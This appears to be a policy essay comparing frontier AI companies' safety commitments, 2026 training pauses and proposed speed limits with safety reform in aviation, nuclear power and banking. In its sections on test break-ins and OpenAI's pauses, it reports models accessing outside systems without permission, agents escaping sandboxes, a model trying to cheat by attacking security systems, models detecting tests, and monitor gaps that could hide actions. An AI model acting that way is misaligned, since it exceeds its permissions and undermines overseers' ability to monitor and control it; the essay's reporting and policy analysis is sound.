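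The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which appeared to have an excellent safety record. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he reports many more near misses than he had expected and concludes that Perrow's theory explains them better. Some of the near misses came from safety measures. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near the early-warning radar at its Thule base in Greenland so that the crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact meant a Soviet attack. In 1968, a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

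Perrow and the Berkeley researchers disagree less than they seem to. Perrow claims that accidents in such systems are inevitable in the long run, and a good record over twenty years doesn't disprove that. The Berkeley researchers showed that good habits can make accidents much rarer, which is valuable if people can recover from the ones that still happen, but less reassuring if a single accident could be irreversible. Carrier crews also repeat the same operations thousands of times and soon find out when they have made a mistake. AI developers have little time to build up that kind of experience with one model before they replace it.

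Perrow's theory also gives a specific reason to slow down, because delays and human checks would make AI systems less tightly coupled, even if the models remained as complex as before. A chatbot is loosely coupled if a person reads its answers before acting on them, while hundreds of AI agents that can change software without waiting for approval are tightly coupled. The agents' developers also don't fully understand how they will interact.

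### What the successful industries shared

The airlines and nuclear companies had several advantages that the chemical industry and NASA lacked.

| | Who heard about problems | What happened to those who ignored them | Who stood behind the system | Who suffered after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | NASA, in confidence | Fines or loss of a licence | FAA | All airlines, if people became afraid to fly |
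| Nuclear power | INPO's inspectors | Bad grades, higher premiums, lost jobs | NRC | All nuclear companies |
| Chemicals, before 2002 | The trade association, through self-assessment | Very little | No regulator enforced the code | All chemical companies |
| Space shuttle | Managers who also had a schedule to keep | Very little before an accident | No outside regulator | NASA |

The last column shows that sharing the consequences of an accident isn't enough. Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the nuclear companies' belief that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Chemical companies were in a similar position after Bhopal, which led them to create a code but not to enforce it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) offers an explanation: each company benefits from the industry's reputation whether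 or not it does its share of the work. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect that reputation by improving public relations, even if pollution stays the same.

INPO's oversight depended on the threat of punishment. It could handle most problems privately because everyone knew that the NRC could close a plant. King and Lenox quote Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The American government tried supervision without that threat in 2004, when it let the largest investment banks join a voluntary programme and assess much of their own risk. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it fundamentally flawed.

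Like the nuclear industry, the frontier AI industry has only a few companies, and a serious accident at one would probably bring stricter rules for all. But most American nuclear companies in 1979 had a local monopoly on selling electricity, so they lost nothing by helping a badly run plant in another state. AI companies compete for the same customers, and what an inspector learns at one could be worth billions to another.

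The oil industry faced similar difficulties after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010. Investigators recommended a safety body modelled on INPO, but acknowledged that oil companies would worry about trade secrets and antitrust lawsuits. They also insisted that the body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied against safety regulation. The industry created a safety centre in 2011 but put it inside the institute. AI evaluators could work inside companies while being employed by an independent organisation, as bank supervisors are. This would avoid control by an industry lobby and some of the concerns about trade secrets and antitrust.

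### Reform usually follows disaster

The FAA and NASA set up the aviation reporting system after 92 people died near Dulles, and airlines introduced crew training after Tenerife and Portland. The nuclear companies founded INPO after Three Mile Island, the chemical industry wrote its code after Bhopal, and the Navy started SUBSAFE after it lost the Thresher. In several of these cases the necessary knowledge already existed, but executives and governments became willing to pay for safety and accept inspection only after the accident.

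Reforms that follow a disaster also tend to address that particular kind of disaster. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress and the oil companies made tankers safer and prepared for another tanker spill. They did much less about the risks of deepwater drilling, which led to the next major American spill, at the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010.

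Near misses can teach some of the same lessons as accidents, with much less harm. The United crew's report in 1974 contained almost everything the TWA crew needed to know, and the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse closely resembled the later accident at Three Mile Island. To learn this way, AI developers would need to treat incidents such as the July 2026 break-in as warnings, even when their own models weren't involved.

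## What have AI companies changed, and has it held?

AI companies began restraining themselves before an AI system had caused a disaster, whereas most industries that reformed did so after a crash or a leak. Since 2019 they have withheld models, published safety policies, promised not to silence critics and, in 2026, stopped some of their training. Such changes are more convincing if the company gives something up to make them, if outsiders can check them, and if the company keeps to them when competitors catch up.

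### The model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

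OpenAI lost little by the delay because it had no product to sell, though some researchers mocked the warning as a publicity stunt. Outsiders could easily verify the delay by checking whether the weights were online. But OpenAI couldn't stop others from reproducing the model. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full-sized model and estimated that copying it cost about $50,000 in computing power.

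Companies still release models in stages, partly because it now suits them commercially. In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and sold access instead, which made misuse easier to stop and protected its revenue. When a company withholds a model's weights today, outsiders can't easily tell whether it does so out of caution or for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading companies followed. Anthropic's policy sorts models into levels inspired by the biosafety rules of American laboratories. A level 2 model might describe how to make a biological weapon, but no more reliably or fully than an internet search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one, so Anthropic promised stronger safeguards before releasing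 such a model.

The policy delayed a product in February 2025. Safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision "painful". The delay was short, but the staff got the tests they wanted, unlike the NASA engineers whose request for photographs of Columbia's wing was refused.

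Anthropic was less faithful to another part of the policy. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the company hadn't finished defining level 4. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had made the old wording outdated, and that the current policy did say which capabilities would require level 4 safeguards. But the policy didn't include the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised. The main list of changes on its website didn't explicitly mention dropping the promise, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it.

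Companies need to revise these policies, or their rules will become outdated, as the biologists' rules did in the 1970s. But an AI company can rewrite its policy just as it becomes inconvenient, without the public hearings that the biologists' rules went through. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its policy so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it said so publicly.

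Since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can now enforce what they publish. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for this law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as well. He takes this as a sign that companies will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another "for real". If he's right, the state may be enforcing the less demanding document.

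### Who can overrule the chief executive?

OpenAI originally gave control of the company to the board of a non-profit, whose directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

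The evidence is mixed on whether this was a failed attempt to put safety before profit, as people often describe it. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever their motive, the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't keep him out, because the staff and the main investor could have rebuilt the company elsewhere.

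In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. OpenAI's non-profit kept a stake of about 26% and the right to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the restructuring, obtained written commitments, including that a safety committee of the non-profit could halt the release of a model. State officials can now hold OpenAI to those commitments, which nobody outside the company could do in 2023. But the committee's members may be reluctant to confront the chief executive, because most of the directors who voted to fire him in 2023 lost their seats when he returned.

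Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's directors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The trust would take charge only after enough founders had left. It could therefore restrain the founders mainly when the employees disagreed with them, though OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023.

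### Letting staff speak

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a promise never to criticise the company and losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up such agreements, support open criticism, let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws wouldn't protect them, because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks they worried about didn't involve any.

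California's 2026 law partly fills that gap. It forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or a responsible manager, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it protects only staff whose work involves assessing or managing such dangers. Engineers on other teams have less protection, as does anyone who goes to a newspaper.

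Staff at AI companies speak more freely than they did in 2024. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing humans within a decade at more than 10% while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). But nearly a quarter of the first people to sign "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it.

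### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company cited the problem of one developer pausing while its rivals carry on.

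The revised policy still contains a weaker promise. The forum post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes it as requiring a company in the lead to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a lead. A company two months ahead would therefore have to wait at most two months, even if its model was still dangerous.

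Anthropic gave up the original promise before the promise had required it to stop training, so competition alone was enough to make it fail. The main value of the old promise was that it applied even when keeping it would hurt the company. A defender could reply that the new version is more honest, since a company shouldn't make an unconditional promise it wouldn't keep.

Both companies have since made broad statements about what they would do in an extreme case. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Constantin quotes OpenAI's leaders as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. Neither company named a test result that would make it act on its statement, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would recognise such a case if it arose.

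### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 several companies found that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. In July OpenAI disclosed the first case, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google over the next two months. Most of the cases came from tests of how well the models could attack computers, and the developers had failed to seal these tests off from the internet.

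Outsiders depended heavily on the companies to find and report these incidents. Anthropic discovered three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed its May incidents only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

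### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a restricted version fairly quickly. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller training and testing continued. In a separate statement, OpenAI acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research".

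The company used the time to separate risky work from the internet and to monitor far more of its models' activity. Automated detectors now pass suspicious behaviour to more powerful AI systems that investigate it. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Because that expense is ongoing, it's probably a better sign of commitment than a two-week stop.

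Anthropic took the opposite position that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. For a few weeks, OpenAI was doing more to slow itself down than Anthropic, even though OpenAI had a reputation for speed and Anthropic for caution. *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* quotes a statement in which Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

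OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published four days later, announced that its new model, Astra, had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks but that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. In one experiment, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra can often tell that it is being tested, so it may act differently elsewhere.

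The new controls soon failed. In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences during the pause. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses and found no trivial way that agents could have reached the internet without its monitors detecting them.

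Outsiders could check part of this. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

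OpenAI's biggest sacrifice may have been halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The model was ready to launch, whereas a pause in training delays a future product. OpenAI still had other products to sell, though. A headline carried by Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that on 6 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated "Critical".

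### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

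Anthropic had already moved dozens of specialists to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. It was also building isolated computing systems to make its model weights harder to steal. The company had postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept updating its best existing models in recent months.

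Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The aim is to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. But Amodei recommends a wait of 60–90 days for the whole industry, and older models can keep doing the same research during the two weeks. Tech Trenches, a sceptical commentator's newsletter, points out that safety and security work is exempt and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Amodei doesn't mention anyone outside the company checking that it waits.

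Outside evaluators have begun work. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees between August and October. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

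METR's finding also supported Amodei's argument for a speed limit, so Anthropic gave up little by publishing it. A report that found a serious fault in the company's safeguards just before a launch would be a harder test of the arrangement.

### How much time did the delays gain?

Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every four months. The table shows how much that length would grow during each delay if the trend continued.

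| Delay | Length | Share of a doubling | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.09 | 6% |
| OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | 0.11 | 8% |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days | 0.11 | 8% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | 0.34 | 27% |
| The wait Amodei recommends for all frontier companies | 60–90 days | 0.49–0.74 | 41–67% |

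Six weeks is therefore about a third of a doubling. If the best systems could do 20-hour tasks when the delay began, rivals that kept to the trend would reach about 25 hours by the end of it, a noticeable but not large gap. Anthropic would lose less than a third of a doubling, because its smaller-scale research continues. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei conceded in a footnote that this work would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

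A delay of the same length also gives up more progress as AI development speeds up. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic gives up about as much progress in six weeks now as it would have in twelve weeks a year earlier, but its safety researchers still get only six weeks of work. This is a reason to put more people on safety as well as delaying. A hundred extra people can do 600 person-weeks of work in six weeks, roughly what one person could do in 12 years, and they can continue after training starts.

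Wang and Soni report that in a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety. The company has a lot of room to expand that work.

### Sacrifice or salesmanship?

Sceptics point out that Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after first selling shares to the public. The sale raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches argues that the company's warnings about AI have repeatedly come around the time of a product launch or a financing event, though it admits it can't prove that anyone planned this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and two more models ten days before the share sale. Customers could still buy everything the company had ready, except some newer models whose general release it had paused.

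The timing doesn't show that the delay was invented for publicity. Anthropic had already disclosed it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, which listed a postponement of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. A company that lies in a prospectus can face legal action, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. It is still unclear how much Anthropic gave up.

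Amodei says the delays were costly and that six weeks is substantial in such a close race. His best example is Mythos. He wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is a full doubling, and much longer than the six weeks that drew the headlines. But a company can still use a model in its own research while withholding it from customers, so Anthropic probably lost more in sales than in capability.

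Anthropic could afford the November delay. It had $131 billion in cash, by Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, and its shares rose on the day of the announcement. But Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that new models drive customers' use and therefore revenue, so repeated or longer delays would be a commercial risk.

OpenAI's motives are equally hard to separate. In September Altman said that because of "everything happening with safety", it would be an ill-advised moment for OpenAI to go public. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* called this a dig at a rival and noted that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready until the following year. OpenAI's two training pauses and halted rollout are stronger evidence of a safety motive, because they interrupted work already under way. But both pauses followed security failures that OpenAI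 had to fix anyway.

Anthropic's delay is more unusual because no accident forced it. It will first be seriously tested in January 2027, when the company has to decide whether its safeguards are ready. If Anthropic waits longer while a competitor takes the lead, the sceptics' case will be much weaker. If it starts on schedule, outsiders will need assessments of the safeguards from METR and other evaluators to tell whether the company was ready or just unwilling to wait longer.

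## How could a binding limit on the pace of AI work?

Anthropic chose the length of its own delay and can end it in January even if nobody outside the company thinks its safeguards are ready. A binding limit would give part of that decision to someone outside the company. Whoever writes one has to specify what regulators would measure, when a company would have to stop and submit its work for review, and who could refuse to let it continue.

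In his second essay on pacing, Amodei outlined a US law that would set a binding limit. Companies would have to assess risks before training, submit their models to tests, host embedded evaluators, wait before using a new model to build its successor, and stop at capability thresholds until their safeguards caught up. He calls this an early outline, and many of the hardest details are still undecided.

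### Assessing risks before training

A company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). These assessments would cover hazards that arise before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. An assessment of its abilities made before training is therefore mostly a forecast. The company can be much more definite about its own precautions, such as whether the training computers can reach the internet, who can copy the weights and how staff would stop the run. An auditor could check all of these before training began.

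Mowshowitz supports independent audits of the assessments but asks who would do them and who would decide what an assessment must contain. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. Still, he values the reports that companies already publish, because they often reveal things that are embarrassing for the company or alarming for everyone else.

### Tests that can block a model

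Government agencies or licensed outside firms would also test frontier models, and the government could block those it considered unsafe. Large companies already test their models before release, so a law requiring tests would add little unless the government could act on the results.

An earlier proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes that power in more detail. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic), and only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on research. These thresholds would exempt universities and small start-ups.

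A fixed cut-off for computing power goes out of date as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing needed each year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁵ in two years, and the rules would no longer cover it. Lawmakers would have to let the regulator lower the cut-off.

The earlier proposal would also limit the government to blocking deployment, so a company could comply by withholding a dangerous model from customers while using it to build the next one. Amodei's newer outline deals with this by extending the rules to training and internal use.

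The law would also have to assign the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that a model is dangerous, a company can go ahead when tests are inconclusive, just as the Challenger launch went ahead when the engineers' evidence of danger was inconclusive. The same test results would stop the company if it had to show that the model is safe. Who bears the burden could matter more than the tests themselves, because current models can often detect when they are being tested, which can make the results inconclusive.

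### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's embedded evaluators resemble bank examiners. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. The examiners read internal documents, question managers and tell the bank what to fix, and their agencies can follow up with formal orders and fines. The law keeps most of what they learn confidential, so a bank can show them things it would never publish.

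AI companies have been giving evaluators access voluntarily. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access close to an employee's at Anthropic since mid-October. A law could make such access a right that the company can't withdraw. It could also make evaluators legally responsible for keeping trade secrets, which would weaken a company's main excuse for withholding material.

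According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, Amodei wants the evaluators to judge whether a company's safety controls are adequate and to confirm that they work as described. Confirming that a control works is ordinary auditing. For example, an evaluator can check the records to see whether the monitoring software covered every agent. Judging whether a control is adequate requires a standard, and there is no agreed standard for frontier AI yet.

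Banking also shows that inspectors can find problems without preventing a disaster. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors hadn't acted forcefully enough. An AI law could guard against this by setting a deadline for fixing each serious problem that inspectors find. A company that missed the deadline would have to stop training until it had fixed the problem.

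### What a waiting period would do

Amodei also proposes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. For an initial 60–90 days, a company couldn't use a substantially more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) says the time would go into safety tests and better security.

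In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod". Control rods absorb some of the particles that keep a nuclear chain reaction going, so operators can slow the reaction without shutting the reactor down.

If a company takes c days to develop each generation of models, and a wait adds a full w days to that time, the company completes 365/(c + w) generations a year. The table shows the effect of a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range.

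| Time to develop a generation | Generations a year without the wait | Generations a year with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 0.8 | 17% |
| Six months | 2 | 1.4 | 29% |
| Three months | 4 | 2.2 | 45% |
| One month | 12 | 3.5 | 71% |
| One week | 52 | 4.5 | 91% |

The wait has the largest effect when self-improvement is fastest. Even if AI could design and train its successor in an afternoon, the wait would limit a company to about 4.9 generations a year. If each generation took a month to develop and doubled the length of the tasks that AI can do, those tasks would become 4,096 times as long in a year without the wait, but about 11 times as long with it.

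This makes the rule easier to accept for people who doubt that self-improvement will speed up much. If each generation keeps taking six months or more, the wait slows development far less than it would in a runaway process. The rule also gives people who expect a runaway process a firm limit on the number of generations.

In practice, the wait wouldn't lengthen each cycle by the full 75 days, because researchers could use the time to prepare data, build data centres and keep working with older models. If 45 of those days overlapped with work that had to happen anyway, a company with one-month generations would still complete about six a year.

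The rule also limits the number of generations but not the size of each step. Companies might respond by making fewer but bigger jumps, which would give safety researchers fewer intermediate models to study. Or they might make many small improvements, none of which counted as "substantially" more capable. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed the wait, so that small gains added up.

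It's also hard to define what a company may not do during the wait. For example, it's unclear whether an engineer could ask the new model to fix a fault in the training software, or use it for safety research that also makes models more capable. Anthropic settles such questions itself under its own 14-day rule. To enforce a legal version, somebody would have to read the records of what the model did inside the company. The embedded evaluators are the obvious people to do that, so the waiting period would probably work badly without them.

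### Thresholds need a common measure

Amodei's last principle would let the government block training or deployment if a model passed a set capability level and the company's safeguards hadn't improved to match. Unlike the companies' own safety frameworks, a legal threshold would apply to every developer, so regulators would need a measurement that worked on every developer's models.

Most capability tests don't stay useful long enough to support a binding limit on the pace of AI work. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki notes that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. He proposes instead using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

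A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lambert's *Perplexity of a probability distribution* gives the formula as 2^H, where H is the uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely words give two bits of uncertainty, so the perplexity is 2², or 4.

Testers calculate perplexity from the probability the model gave each word that actually came next. Suppose it gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

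OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number. It doesn't state the base, so the third column of the table assumes the natural logarithm, which is the usual choice.

| Model | Log-perplexity | As unsure as a choice among | What OpenAI saw at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 words | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 words | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 words | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
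| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 words | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the last row but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a score that nobody will exceed until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

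Altman and Brockman adopted the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would combine perplexity with other tests and want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

### What perplexity misses

Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. Models become far more capable when they learn to reason step by step, but their perplexity doesn't improve. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes this as one of two obvious problems with the proposal. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based only on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

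The second problem, which Pachocki also concedes, is that companies can't directly compare their scores. They test on different text and divide it into tokens differently. A model that divides text into smaller pieces makes more predictions, many of them easier, so its perplexity looks lower.

*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* offers a partial solution by spreading a model's total prediction error over a common number of tokens. Suppose model A divides a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 3.5, while model B divides it into 120 and has a perplexity of 3. Adjusted to A's 100 tokens, B's perplexity is 3^(120/100), or about 3.7, which is worse than A's 3.5, so A is the better predictor.

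Microsoft has shown that two companies can compare their models directly if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies also divide text into tokens in the same way. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, said other companies might need to report the error per byte of text instead, and would need shared test material.

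Regulators would have to choose that material carefully. OpenAI's published scores are based on its own internal code, which suits tracking its own progress but is less useful for assessing models trained mainly for other work. If regulators used a public text, developers could train on it and make the measurement unreliable.

Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any particular danger. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. The score is an average, so one disastrous mistake in a long document barely affects it. If a model gave a crucial word in a 10,000-token document a probability of 1 in 1,000, that mistake would raise its log-perplexity by about 0.0007.

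Equal improvements in the score may not mean equal improvements in ability either. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near that limit, even as each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. If he is right, regulators might set the next threshold too far away.

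A legal limit on perplexity would also change developers' incentives. They now want the score to fall, but under a limit they would gain by keeping it just high enough to comply and improving the model in other ways, such as longer reinforcement learning. This is a strong reason to combine perplexity with tests of what the finished system can do.

Perplexity still has practical advantages. Developers can measure it throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit. A model in pretraining also seems less likely to underperform deliberately than a finished model that detects it is being tested for dangerous skills.

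But Pachocki didn't specify how developers would measure the monitoring milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Some rivals may be slow to publish their scores for unrelated reasons. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to release its figures but notes that US securities law makes this risky until at least 14 December, because the company has just sold shares to the public. Developers could avoid much of this difficulty if the law required them to report scores confidentially to a regulator.

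### What existing rules can do

Existing American rules mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law doesn't let the state stop a training run, but California could penalise a company that broke a promise to pause made in its safety framework, unless the company had changed the framework first. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue.

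New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar disclosure duties. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. None of the three limits the pace of AI work.

The European Union comes closer. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model and require a company to restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. This is much like the power to block deployment that Anthropic wants for the US government. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't directly stop an American company from training a model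 at home or using it internally, though the prospect of losing European customers may make the company more careful.

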